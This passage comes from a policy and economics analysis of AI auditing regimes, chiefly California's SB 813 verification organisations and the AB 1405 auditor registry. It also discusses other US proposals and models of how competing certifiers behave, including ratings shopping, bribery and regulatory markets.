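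The Act that Newsom signed, which has no commission or tiers, is closer to what these associations asked for. By 1 January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs, after considering existing standards and aligning the criteria with them where practicable. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so developers will have input on the criteria for their auditors.

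Each applicant must propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods it intends to use. The agency will judge whether an IVO is competent and independent, much as ANAB does with certifiers. ANAB's certifiers all audit against the same published standard, but IVOs may use different tests and reach verdicts that cannot be compared, unless the agency's criteria limit which tests they can use.

An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rule bars a developer from promising a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still punish a strict auditor in the more common way, by hiring a different one the next year.

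The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and must consider misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and departures from appropriate standards. The MRO versions and the first version with a commission also allowed removal when an approved product caused harm and made designations expire after three years, but the Act does neither.

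The reporting duties are weaker too. Under the first commission version, IVOs would have published aggregated results of their assessments and said whether developers had made the changes the IVOs prescribed. Under the Act, an IVO's annual report must cover only its standards and methods, changes in its governance and funding that bear on its independence, and changes to its application. IVOs need not report what share of their clients pass, the most basic figure for comparing their strictness and detecting whether standards have slackened.

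### What an audit is worth in court

Under the Act, the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A law-firm article on Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but describes the exact meaning as unclear.

The provision refers to whether an audit took place, not whether its result was favourable, so an audit that found serious problems the developer then ignored could presumably help the claimant. The provision also does not mention IVOs. An audit by an ordinary registered auditor seems to count if it follows an identified standard, so an IVO's designation may give its clients no formal advantage in court. If the Consumer Attorneys are right that judges could always consider such evidence, the Act changes little for anyone.

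A small legal benefit may nevertheless create better incentives than a large one. In the earlier example, suppose that courts examine audits closely, so that a strict audit reduces expected damages by $5 million and a lenient one by $1 million. After paying for the safety work, the developer gains $2 million from the strict audit and $500,000 from the lenient one. But if courts cannot tell the two apart and both reduce damages by $3 million, the developer gains nothing from the strict audit and $2.5 million from the lenient one. The incentive therefore depends on how well judges and juries can assess an AI audit, which no court has yet had to do under this Act.

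A developer may also commission several audits and show the court the most favourable one, since neither Act forbids this. The claimant's lawyers might obtain the others through pre-trial disclosure, but they would first have to learn that the audits existed.

### Registration under AB 1405

From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must first register with the Government Operations Agency. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An audit of whether a large developer follows its published safety framework would probably qualify, because a 2025 California law requires large developers to have and follow one. An audit for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate probably would not, because the certificate is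 voluntary.

To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and supplies information for a public website, including the laws under which it audits, any accreditations it holds, the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The Act does not require applicants to be accredited by a body such as ANAB or to pass an examination or inspection, and the agency must state that registration is not an endorsement. The fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme, so the agency, unlike some private accreditors, has no financial reason to want more audits.

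Registered auditors must follow rules of conduct:

- They may not audit a company if a financial, business or employment tie would be expected to impair their objectivity. Reasonable payment for the audit does not count as such a tie.
- They may not evaluate their own work, such as a control they designed for the client.
- They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
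- Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the client while they are taking part in the audit.

The rule on auditors taking jobs with their clients became weaker as the bill advanced. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the earlier version barred auditors from working for a client until 12 months after the audit. The Act bars this only until the audit ends, which gives an auditor who hopes for a job with the client a reason to write a favorable report. The bill became stronger in other respects. The 2025 version covered only audits that a state law required, and there were none at that time. Legislators later widened the scope and gave the agency the power to investigate auditors and remove them from the registry.

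The auditor's report must set out the scope, results and supporting evidence, suggest remedies where appropriate, and say whether the client follows its own safety protocols within the scope of the audit. It must also disclose anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in its access to systems or information. These disclosures are a useful addition to ISO/IEC 42006, under which the certifier decides for itself whether it has seen enough, because they let a reader see what was missing. But the Act only requires the auditor to give the report to the client, who can then decide whether to show it to customers and the public.

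An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, after written notice and a chance to correct or contest the violation, and the agency can refer the case to the Attorney General. Unregistered auditors may not do covered work, so losing registration is in effect losing a licence. This is a heavier sanction than a private accreditor can impose on a certifier whose clients don't need accredited certificates.

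The Act is weakest at detecting auditors' misconduct. The agency may investigate when it receives a report of a violation, but the Act doesn't require it to inspect auditors regularly or observe them at work. ANAB does both. A developer will complain about an incompetent or dishonest auditor who costs it money, but it has no reason to report one who was too lenient. The auditor's own employees are better placed to report leniency, and the Act forbids auditors from silencing or punishing them.

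Licensed accountants satisfy the Act's rules on independence if they follow their profession's own standards, and its rules on reports if they follow those standards and cover the required subjects. When the agency finds that an accountant has broken the Act, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. California thus has two supervisors for the same work. Accountants may well face stricter discipline than other auditors, since their profession's rules are older and more detailed. But if the agency later adopts tougher standards of independence or competence, accountants who follow their profession's rules will automatically satisfy them, so the agency cannot raise the standard for the whole market on its own.

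### The governor's order

On 18 September 2026 Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of the deadlines forward. According to the article on Mondaq, the agency must now publish the criteria and procedures for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than the Act requires. The registry was originally due to open on 1 January 2029. The article gives the new date as 1 May 2027 in its description of AB 1405 and as 1 December 2027 in its list of deadlines. December seems more likely, since the order reportedly advanced deadlines by about a year. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins on 1 January 2029.

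Registered and unregistered auditors may compete for the same work for a year or more. The better-organised auditors will probably register early, so if researchers compare the two groups, this selection effect could account for some of the difference.

The order also requires the agency to work with national experts and send the governor recommendations by 16 November 2026. These will cover whether IVOs should work on site at the most advanced AI companies, whether IVOs should verify those companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments, and whether the government should verify a "kill switch" for their models. The recommendations would not have the force of law. An auditor who works on site sees far more than one who visits, but may get to know the staff and come to share their view of the risks. How well the arrangement protects auditors' independence would depend on who picks them and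 how long they stay, which the order does not specify.

### Laws that require an audit

California built a system for approving auditors after repeated attempts to require audits failed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists several bills from which legislators removed an audit requirement. One of them became the 2025 law on advanced AI. Its original version would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year.

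The committee found a possible explanation in a letter opposing AB 1405, a bill to create rules for auditors' conduct. Four trade associations, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, wrote that the AI auditing "ecosystem" was "virtually non-existent", with no comprehensive audit procedures and no robust rules for auditors' conduct. Their objection has some force against a sudden audit mandate, because a developer forced to hire an auditor when few are competent may get a useless audit, but it is a much weaker objection to registering auditors.

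The day after signing the two auditor Acts, Newsom signed SB 1119, which does require audits. The law firm WilmerHale reports on Mondaq that operators of companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, must have independent child-safety audits. As the bill stood in July, according to the Assembly committee, operators would undergo an audit every year, and the Attorney General would set professional standards for the auditors and could pass information from the reports to public prosecutors. SB 1119 also allows a child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or the child's parent, to sue. Under the first version of SB 813, by contrast, a voluntary certificate would have blocked such a lawsuit.

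The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in 2026, and a committee analysis that July said Governor JB Pritzker had signalled that he would sign it. The bill would require large-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire a third party every year to check whether they comply with the law, including their duty to follow a published safety framework. The auditor would have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit. State officials could read the full report, and the developer would publish a summary.

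The committee's account of SB 315 leaves open who qualifies as an auditor. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the trade associations were surely right that AI has few of these. Illinois relies on disclosure instead of approving auditors in advance. The report must name the people involved, describe the methods and reveal conflicts of interest. State officials who read every developer's report could notice that one auditor always finds fewer problems than the others, but only if they have the time and expertise to compare the reports.

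In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require large developers to hire a federally licensed auditor, or IVO, twice a year. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and suspend or revoke their licences. IVOs would check compliance and also judge whether a developer's safety framework was adequate, which leaves more room for leniency than checking compliance does.

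The draft's main advantage is that the Center would receive the results of every audit and also evaluate AI systems itself. If an IVO found a developer's safeguards adequate but the Center's own tests found them weak, the comparison would provide a partial check on the IVO's audit. A discussion draft has no legal force, and a later bill could omit any of these provisions.

The White House, by contrast, favours self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale. Executives of leading AI companies met President Trump in late September 2026 and endorsed this approach. Under self-regulation, no federal law would stop a developer from hiring a lenient auditor or going without one.

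The table below compares who has power over the auditor in each scheme. The entries for Illinois, SB 1119 and the federal draft are based on the Assembly committee's mid-2026 descriptions. The last row is an Anthropic proposal that the committee also describes.

| Scheme | Who approves auditors | Who can withdraw approval | Who chooses and pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (IVOs) | A California state agency | The same agency | The developer may do both |
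| AB 1405 (registry) | The same agency registers auditors but does not endorse them | The agency; the accountancy board investigates accountants | The developer may do both |
| Illinois SB 315 | No approving body named | None named | The developer hires the auditor |
| SB 1119 | The Attorney General sets professional standards | None named | Not specified |
| Federal draft | A federal centre licenses IVOs | The same centre | The developer hires a licensed IVO |
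| Anthropic's proposal | Possibly a licensing system | Not specified | The developer engages an evaluator; public or pooled money could pay |

The developer chooses its auditor in every entry where the table shows who makes the choice. Legislators have tried to make auditors more independent mainly by controlling who may enter the market, which leaves developers with most of their power over the auditors they hire.

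### Several states and several designators

California has only one designating agency, but other states are creating their own. WilmerHale counts California as the third state to enact a law on independent verification of AI, after Connecticut and Virginia. This seems to conflict with Senator McNerney's office, which calls SB 813 the first such AI safety law in the nation, though the three laws may differ enough for both claims to be defensible. TechNet also mentions a proposal in Ohio and describes Connecticut's scheme as a pilot programme.

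The number of government accreditors is growing as each state develops its own scheme. TechNet predicts that developers will face several sets of "best practices" that may be technically incompatible. The association represents companies that would prefer fewer rules, but its prediction is reasonable because the states are working separately. Standards could also fall. An auditor that fails to qualify in California could be designated by a less demanding state and advertise itself as government-approved, and few customers would know the difference.

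How much this matters depends on how readily one state accepts another's approval. California's agency must, where practicable, accept audits prepared for substantially similar requirements, provided that they also meet California's own. If the agency checks this carefully, developers avoid duplicate audits and California's standard is maintained. If it saves time by accepting audits from elsewhere without careful checks, the most lenient recognised scheme could set the effective standard for the rest. A single federal licence that replaced the state schemes could remove this problem, but the standard for every developer would then depend on how strict one federal office was.

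### Who should pay the evaluator

In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework that addresses payment as well as approval. In 2024 the company had expected some form of third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but wanted to experiment first because nobody yet knew what would work. Its position had hardened by 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for qualified third parties to test advanced models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed to meet high safety standards.

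Under the framework, as quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would regularly engage at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the developer's most capable models and publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the developer's main conclusions. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish its concerns, including any about the developer's conduct during the review. Leniency would be riskier for the evaluator than under AB 1405, because outside experts could compare the published review with the public version of the risk report and with later events.

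Anthropic also suggested that governments set standards for evaluators, explore a licensing system, and either fund evaluators directly or arrange a pool that developers pay into and evaluators are paid from. A pool could remove the threat of losing income when an angry client leaves. Without one, an evaluator with four equal clients normally loses a quarter of its income when that happens.

A pool would remove the pressure on evaluators to please developers only if evaluators' pay did not depend on developers choosing them. If developers still pick their evaluators and the pool pays for each review, an evaluator that nobody picks earns nothing. The pool would have to pay evaluators a fixed budget, or someone other than the developer would have to assign the reviews. Anthropic's framework, which would apply to Anthropic itself, leaves the choice of evaluator with the developer. Randomised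 trials in other sectors have tested what changes when the client loses that choice.

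## Economic theory of competing certifiers

Most of the schemes described so far let developers choose who assesses them. Economists have modelled this kind of choice for decades, mainly for credit ratings and technical standards. In their models, competition can affect certification because applicants retry until a certifier passes them by mistake, because certifiers pass weak applicants on purpose to win business, or because applicants sort themselves among certifiers with different published standards. Competition does harm in some models but not in others, mostly because the models are based on different assumptions about what buyers can see.

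### Shopping with unchanged standards

Suppose that half of all AI systems are adequate and that every certifier applies the same standard honestly. Adequate systems always pass. Each certifier passes an inadequate system with probability 0.2, the certifiers' mistakes are independent, and developers can hide failed assessments.

An inadequate system fails two attempts in a row with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so it gets a certificate within two attempts with probability 0.36. Within n attempts, the probability is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. Because adequate and inadequate systems are equally common and every adequate system passes, the share of certified systems that are adequate is 1/(2 − 0.8ⁿ).

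| Attempts available | Chance that an inadequate system gets a certificate | Share of certified systems that are adequate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

When the number of certifiers rises from one to five, the share of certificates that are wrong rises from one in six to two in five, although no certifier has become less careful. An accreditor that examined each certifier separately would find the same 20 percent error rate as before and might conclude that nothing had changed.

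Developers will use all five attempts if the certificate is valuable enough. Each attempt has the same 0.2 chance of success, so if one retry is worth its price, so is the next. At $100,000 an attempt, retrying is profitable if the certificate is worth more than $500,000. A large accreditation gap therefore encourages developers to shop around even when all certifiers are honest.

The example depends heavily on the certifiers making different mistakes. *Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models issuers of financial assets who see several credit ratings and disclose only the best. When an asset is simple, the agencies' ratings are similar and issuers gain little by shopping. When it is complex enough, the ratings differ enough to make shopping worthwhile. Suppose an asset is worth 100 and each agency, independently, is equally likely to rate it 10 too high or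 10 too low. Each agency is right on average, but the higher of two ratings averages 105. If the errors were only 1 in either direction, it would average 100.5.

Advanced AI systems are closer to the complex asset, since assessors have no settled way to judge them. But AI certifiers may also share blind spots, for example because they all use the same public tests. Suppose a tenth of inadequate systems would pass every certifier, and the rest have an 11 percent chance of passing each attempt. A single certifier still wrongly passes 20 percent of inadequate systems, but five attempts raise the figure to 50 percent, rather than the 67 percent expected if certifiers' mistakes were independent. Shared mistakes therefore limit the damage from shopping among certifiers, but they also make a second opinion less useful.

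Buyers who know about shopping can correct for it. With five certifiers, they can treat a certificate as 60 percent reliable and pay accordingly. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) describes Skreta and Veldkamp's model as one in which issuers profit from naive buyers who do not make this correction. Buyers who make it avoid overpaying on average, but they still cannot tell which certificates are wrong.

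### Deliberate leniency

A certifier may also pass a system that it knows to be inadequate. Honesty is the more profitable choice if

chance of exposure × future profit lost > gain from pleasing the client.

Suppose a client offers a certifier business worth $1 million for a favourable result. A false certificate is discovered with probability 0.25, and a certifier that is caught loses all its future profit. The market's total future profit is $10 million, shared equally among the certifiers.

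| Certifiers | Future profit of each | Expected loss from leniency | More profitable choice | Exposure chance at which honesty breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $2.5 million | Honesty | 0.1 |
| 2 | $5 million | $1.25 million | Honesty | 0.2 |
| 3 | $3.3 million | $0.83 million | Leniency | 0.3 |
| 5 | $2 million | $0.5 million | Leniency | 0.5 |

Adding a third certifier reverses the inequality because each certifier then has less to lose. The last column shows that the number of certifiers matters only over a middle range of exposure probabilities. Even a monopolist gains from leniency if the chance of exposure is below one in ten, while all five certifiers stay honest if it is above one in two. Much of what an AI auditor checks happens inside the developer, where outsiders may never discover a false report, so AI auditing could well fall in the lowest range, where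 concern for reputation doesn't keep any certifier honest.

Strausz (2004) derived a condition of this kind from a full model of the market in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*. In each period a new producer arrives with one product, whose quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Buyers would pay an amount equal to the quality, but they observe it only after buying. Without a certifier, every product sells for the average quality, 0.5.

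A certifier offers to measure quality exactly and publish it for a price p. Producers with quality above 2p accept. The products left over have qualities between 0 and 2p, so they sell for p on average, and a producer with quality exactly 2p earns p with or without a certificate. The certifier can also secretly offer to sell a perfect score without testing the product. A producer that would otherwise go uncertified will pay up to 1 − p for this, the difference in price between a perfect product and an uncertified one. Strausz assumes that buyers always detect a false certificate after the sale and never trust that certifier again.

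The certifier stays honest if

[δ / (1 − δ)] × (1 − 2p) × (p − c) ≥ λ × (1 − p).

Here δ is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period, c is the cost of a test, and λ is the share of the bribe's value that reaches the certifier, which is 1 for cash and lower for indirect favours. The left side is the certifier's expected future profit and the right side is the largest bribe.

With δ = 0.9, c = 0 and λ = 1, a monopolist's most profitable price is 0.25, at which half of all producers buy certification. It earns 0.125 a period on average, and its future profit is worth 9 × 0.125 = 1.125. This exceeds the largest bribe, 0.75, so the monopolist stays honest. If two certifiers charge the same price and split the demand equally, each one's future profit is worth only 0.56, so taking the bribe is more profitable. At these parameter values, no other price would keep the two certifiers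 honest either.

Strausz concludes that price competition leaves one honest certifier, which charges the lowest price at which honesty pays. In the example this is about 0.13, roughly half the monopolist's preferred price, so producers benefit from the competition even though only one certifier remains. The result requires buyers to know the lowest price that keeps a certifier honest and to distrust any certifier that charges less. Buyers of AI audits are unlikely to know this price, and if they accept the cheapest certificate anyway, prices can fall below it.

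Bolton and colleagues reach a different result about honesty. In their model, a rating agency posts its fee and shows the issuer a proposed rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. Nobody pays for a bad rating, so the agency inflates its ratings whenever the fee exceeds the expected loss from damage to its reputation. In a two-period version, where an agency with a damaged reputation loses the next period's profit, competition lowers the fee and that profit in proportion, so the condition for honesty is the same for one agency as for two. In the dollar example, if competition among five certifiers cut the fee for a lenient report to $200,000, the expected loss of $500,000 would still keep them honest.

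The two models differ in what the certifier gains from leniency. If it gains only its ordinary fee, competition reduces both the temptation to be lenient and the future profit. If the client will pay closer to what the certificate is worth, the temptation stays large however many certifiers there are. An AI certificate that blocked lawsuits, as under the first version of California's SB 813, would have been worth far more than an audit fee, so it is closer to Strausz's case.

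A developer cannot easily bribe its auditor openly, but it can reward the auditor by buying other services. Strausz notes the allegation that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen obtained lucrative extra work from Enron, an energy company, in return for certifying false accounts. The rules in ISO/IEC 42006 and AB 1405 against auditing one's own advice make such payments harder. Strausz warns that rules of this kind can also backfire. When American legislators separated auditing from consulting in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, they reduced the future income that an auditor stood to lose if caught certifying falsely. Separation should help if consulting work is mostly a reward for leniency, but could hurt if it is mostly ordinary business that an exposed auditor would lose.

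The value of future business to a certifier can also change while the number of certifiers stays the same. Bolton and colleagues find that credit rating agencies are more likely to inflate ratings near the end of a boom, when they expect less future business, and when an issuer is large or returns often. AI auditors in a growing market have a reason to protect their reputations. But a few large developers may provide much of their income, which would give each of those developers more influence than a typical client has in a market with many buyers.

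Even if competition leaves certifiers as honest as before, issuers can still shop for good ratings. Bolton and colleagues find that one honest agency serves the market better than two if enough investors take ratings at face value. With two agencies, the issuer has more chances to get a good rating, and it sets a high price aimed at the trusting investors, which drives away the sophisticated ones. But two honest agencies do better than one that inflates its ratings. This is the clearest argument for competition in their model, although it applies only when few investors are trusting and a second rating adds little information. If all the agencies inflate their ratings, the market does worse than it would with no ratings.

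### Different published standards

In the cases discussed so far, a developer wants the easiest certificate it can find, but that changes when buyers know how strict each certifier is. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, studied sponsors of technical standards, who need an outside body's approval to persuade users to adopt their technology. The bodies differ in how far they favour the sponsor over the user. In their model, sponsors of attractive technologies choose friendlier bodies and make fewer concessions to users, while those with less attractive technologies need approval from a stricter body.

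For example, suppose buyers will use an AI system only if they think it is at least 80 percent likely to be adequate. Before any audit, they put the chance at 75 percent for an established developer's system and 40 percent for a newcomer's. Adequate systems always pass the audit. A friendly certifier also passes half of the inadequate ones, while a strict certifier passes a tenth.

| Developer and certifier | Chance of passing | Chance that a certified system is adequate | Will buyers use it? |
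|---|---|---|---|
| Established, friendly | 0.88 | 0.86 | Yes |
| Established, strict | 0.78 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Newcomer, friendly | 0.70 | 0.57 | No |
| Newcomer, strict | 0.46 | 0.87 | Yes |

The established developer chooses the friendly certifier, because its certificate is easier to get and buyers will accept it. The newcomer has to choose the strict one. Both certifiers stay in business and neither has any reason to copy the other, so their standards diverge without collapsing.

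The two developers' certified systems are about equally likely to be adequate, at 86 and 87 percent. Comparing the certifiers by how their clients' systems turned out would therefore show almost no difference, although one certifier is five times as likely to pass an inadequate system. This is because the strict certifier has the weaker applicants, a selection effect that would also mislead a simple comparison in real data. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, by Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, reports evidence consistent with this sorting among standards bodies.

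Lerner and Tirole find that when few types of certifier exist, a sponsor may be unable to get the one it prefers and has to offer users more than it would like. An AI developer in that position might publish more of its test results, or give customers better terms if the system fails. If a certifier friendlier to the developer became available, the developer could withdraw these offers, and users would get less even though no existing standard had changed.

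Lerner and Tirole find that regulation cannot improve on private choices when a technology is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation makes society worse off when the technology is attractive. Their model deals with sponsors and users, who can each decline a bad bargain, but the people harmed by a cyberattack or a biological weapon made with an AI system never agreed to its use. A certificate that satisfies customers may be much too weak to protect them, so the argument for leaving the choice to the market has less force for the most dangerous systems.

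### When a monopoly reveals less

A monopolist can also be a poor certifier. Some economists, including Lizzeri in a 1999 model that Bolton and colleagues cite, assume that certifiers follow a disclosure rule they announce in advance. A monopolist that follows its rule honestly can still choose one that gives buyers very little information.

Suppose again that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that testing is free, and that buyers think any uncertified product is worthless. A monopoly certifier announces that it will give every producer the same certificate. Buyers learn nothing from the certificate, so they pay 0.5, the average quality, for a certified product. The certifier can then charge almost 0.5, and every producer pays because it would otherwise earn nothing. No other rule would earn the certifier more, because buyers would pay at most 0.5 per product on average.

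Now a rival offers to measure quality exactly for a fee of 0.3. Every producer with quality above 0.3 does better by switching. The products left with the old certifier have an average quality of only 0.15, so its certificate is worth no more than that. Competition gives buyers better information in this case, because they learn the exact quality of 70 percent of products.

The monopolist's scheme works only if going uncertified is ruinous. That is plausible where the law requires a certificate, but not in today's AI market, where many customers buy uncertified systems. The certifier must also control what its certificate reveals. *Certification Design with Common Values* contrasts credit rating agencies, which use their own scales, with markets where a separate body such as ISO designs the standard. Certifiers working to ISO/IEC 42001 therefore have less room for this kind of abuse than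 California's IVOs, which will propose their own methods.

A certificate can also have several tiers, offered by one certifier or by rivals. A single pass mark gives developers no reason to exceed it, and those that find it too demanding may do nothing. Suppose 40 developers hold a strict certificate that requires 10 units of safety work, and a new basic certificate requires 4. If 15 of the 40 drop down to the basic tier, total work falls by 15 × 6 = 90 units. If each previously uncertified developer that joins the basic tier adds 4 units, at least 23 must join for total work to rise. A basic tier is therefore most useful where few developers meet the strict standard and most harmful where nearly all do. Total work is also a crude measure, because the developers that drop down may be the few that build the most dangerous systems.

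Finer grades tell buyers more about quality, but they also increase what a producer would pay for a false top grade. Pollrich and Wagner argue in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that a certifier can reduce the threat of bribery by revealing less precise information. In Strausz's market, a worthless product with a false perfect score sells for 1. If the best certificate shows only that quality is in the upper half, the same product sells for about 0.75, so its owner would pay a smaller bribe.

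### Disclosed attempts

Disclosing every certification attempt reduces shopping the most. In the opening example, adequate systems always pass, so one disclosed failure proves that a system is inadequate and makes a retry useless. The share of certified systems that are adequate then returns to 0.83, however many certifiers there are.

Real certifiers also fail some adequate systems. If they fail an adequate system 10% of the time, a system that passes on its first attempt has a 0.82 probability of being adequate, while one that passes after a single failure has a 0.36 probability. Buyers who saw the record would treat those two certificates very differently. A developer whose adequate system failed by chance would find it harder to recover, which is a drawback, but it could still collect further passes.

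Additional certifiers can be an advantage if each developer must use more than one and publish all the results. An inadequate system has a 4 percent chance of passing two independent assessments, so 96 percent of the systems that pass both are adequate, compared with 74 percent under hidden shopping between two certifiers. Bolton and colleagues find that requiring issuers to buy ratings from both agencies would eliminate ratings shopping and the incentive to inflate, since each agency would be paid regardless of the rating it gave. The benefit is smaller if certifiers share blind spots. If a tenth of inadequate systems fool every certifier, the share of passing systems that are adequate cannot exceed 91 percent, however many assessments are required.

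Developers can evade disclosure by approaching certifiers informally and applying only to the one that seems likely to approve. Bolton and colleagues expect issuers to do the same, and suggest that a regulator may have to audit the process. California's two new Acts do not prevent even the basic form of shopping.

Disclosure is less effective against deliberate leniency, because a client that gets a lenient pass the first time has no failure to report. Changing how certifiers are paid addresses this more directly. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, a fee paid in advance removes the incentive to inflate ratings, because the agency loses no income by giving a bad one. But an agency that has already been paid also has no reason to do careful work, and issuers that expect worthless ratings will not hire one. Bolton and colleagues therefore add oversight of rating methods. This combination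 still assumes that the agency does not expect a later reward, such as next year's contract.

Disclosing failed applications also affects which published standard developers choose. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2008) studies tiered certification and how openly certifiers operate. In Bolton and colleagues' summary of this line of work, sellers may apply to the strictest certifiers first if buyers cannot tell that a failure has been concealed. If failures are made public, some developers may avoid that risk by going straight to an easier certifier. A disclosure rule could therefore make certificates more reliable but discourage developers from attempting the most demanding ones.

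### A legal minimum

A minimum standard does not stop shopping that relies on certifiers' mistakes, because every certifier in the opening example already meets the standard. Suppose the law requires better tests, which halve the error rate from 0.2 to 0.1. With five hidden attempts, an inadequate system still gets a certificate with probability 0.41, about twice its chance with a single attempt at the old error rate. Three hidden attempts are enough to cancel the improvement.

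A minimum standard deters deliberate leniency only if it is enforced. In the example with five certifiers, leniency brought each one $1 million at an expected loss of $500,000. Back-checks that raised the chance of exposure from 0.25 to above 0.5 would make leniency unprofitable. So would a penalty of more than $2 million on top of the lost business, at the original chance of exposure. A legislature that permits many certifiers therefore needs either more inspections or larger penalties to keep them as honest as a few would be.

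Competing certifiers may help expose each other's mistakes if they or others produce evidence of them. Piccolo and Shapiro (2022), in *Credit Ratings and Market Information*, show that trading in credit risk makes rating errors more visible and so gives rating agencies a reason to be accurate, including when there are several of them. They find that this effect is specific to the market for credit risk. AI has no comparable price that moves soon after a bad certificate, so repeat tests and incident reports would have to expose errors instead, probably more slowly.

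When certifiers publish different standards, a legal minimum raises the most lenient certifier's standard and leaves the strict ones unchanged. Suppose the law lets certifiers pass at most 30 percent of inadequate systems. The established developer's chance of passing then falls from 88 to 83 percent. The newcomer still needs the strict certifier, because buyers would see only a 69 percent chance that its system was adequate if it had passed just the minimum test. The certifiers' standards would continue to differ, but by less.

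### Buyers who can tell certifiers apart

What buyers know matters most to which standard each developer chooses. If buyers can see that a system has a certificate but not who issued it, the newcomer gains nothing by choosing the strict certifier, so it would take the easier test. Buyers who understood this would refuse its systems, while the established developer would carry on as before. Unclear labels thus shut out developers without a reputation, and the strict certifier loses the clients that needed it. If buyers trust the certificate anyway, the newcomer sells systems that are only 57 percent likely to be adequate.

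When certifiers are of equal quality, hidden shopping remains a problem even if buyers know which one certified a developer, because they still can't see how many others the developer tried first. Knowing the certifier's name does help against deliberate leniency, since buyers can punish the certifier that lied rather than lose faith in all of them. If exposure damages every certifier equally, each one bears only part of the harm from its own leniency.

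The same reasoning applies to accreditors, whose clients are the certifiers, but accreditors are less likely to be exposed. If a false certificate comes to light with probability 0.25, and the public then traces the failure to the accreditor one time in five, the accreditor's probability of exposure is only 0.05. Peer evaluation can compensate if the evaluators find lax practices that customers would miss.

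## Models of AI developers under private regulators

Two proposals apply the idea of competing certifiers to AI developers, and two game-theory models cover how developers might respond. The proposals would create private regulators, which do more than auditors because they write their own requirements, check whether developers meet them and penalise those that do not. A government would license these regulators and so act as their accreditor.

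### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Clark and Hadfield proposed that governments create a market in regulation. Both had posts at the AI developer OpenAI at the time, and Clark later co-founded Anthropic. They set out the scheme in more detail in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023).

A government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve this outcome. Every developer in the field must buy the services of one of these regulators, but can choose which one and switch later. The government keeps measuring the results and can restrict, suspend or revoke a licence. Under self-regulation, the industry would choose the outcome as well as the method.

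The argument for the scheme has five premises:

1. Overseeing AI takes technical methods, probably including AI tools, that legislatures and public agencies are too slow and too poorly equipped to invent.
2. AI companies can invent such methods, but they should not decide how much risk or discrimination society accepts, because voters cannot hold them to account.
3. A government can set the outcome and leave the method to others, as long as it can tell whether they have achieved the outcome.
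4. Independent firms will invest in better methods if they can profit from selling them.
5. Private regulators that must achieve the outcome to keep their licences will compete on cost and efficiency, not on leniency.

The fifth premise is the reply to the objection that lenient regulators gain clients, but it is only as strong as the third premise. Car accidents are frequent enough to expose a lax regulator within months, but disasters are too rare for that. If a lenient regulator's clients have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a strict regulator's have a 0.1 percent chance, the lenient regulator has a 95 percent chance of a clean record after five years and the strict one has a 99.5 percent chance. A government that looked only at outcomes would probably renew both licences.

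Hadfield and Clark's example of a rare disaster is a biological weapon made with the help of an AI model. Developers would have to hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A group of experts would license companies whose work gave "high confidence" that the model was safe from such misuse, and would keep re-evaluating them. This is a sensible way to handle a risk that can't be measured by counting incidents, but the experts would judge methods and test results rather than outcomes, much as existing accreditors do.

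Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators might help their clients to cheat, but reply that a government would have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, could compare data from several regulators, and could expect each regulator to have a reason to expose rivals that won business by cheating. They concede that none of this works without a well-funded government willing to revoke licences. As examples of weak oversight, they cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight, and the American aviation regulator's underfunded oversight of Boeing before two 737 MAX aircraft crashed.

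Hadfield and Clark also want several regulators, each with several clients, and easy switching between them so that regulators have to keep improving. Both conditions are hard to meet for the most advanced AI. If only two or three companies develop a particular kind of system, they cannot support that many regulators. Easy switching also helps developers escape strict regulators, so it makes the government's monitoring more important.

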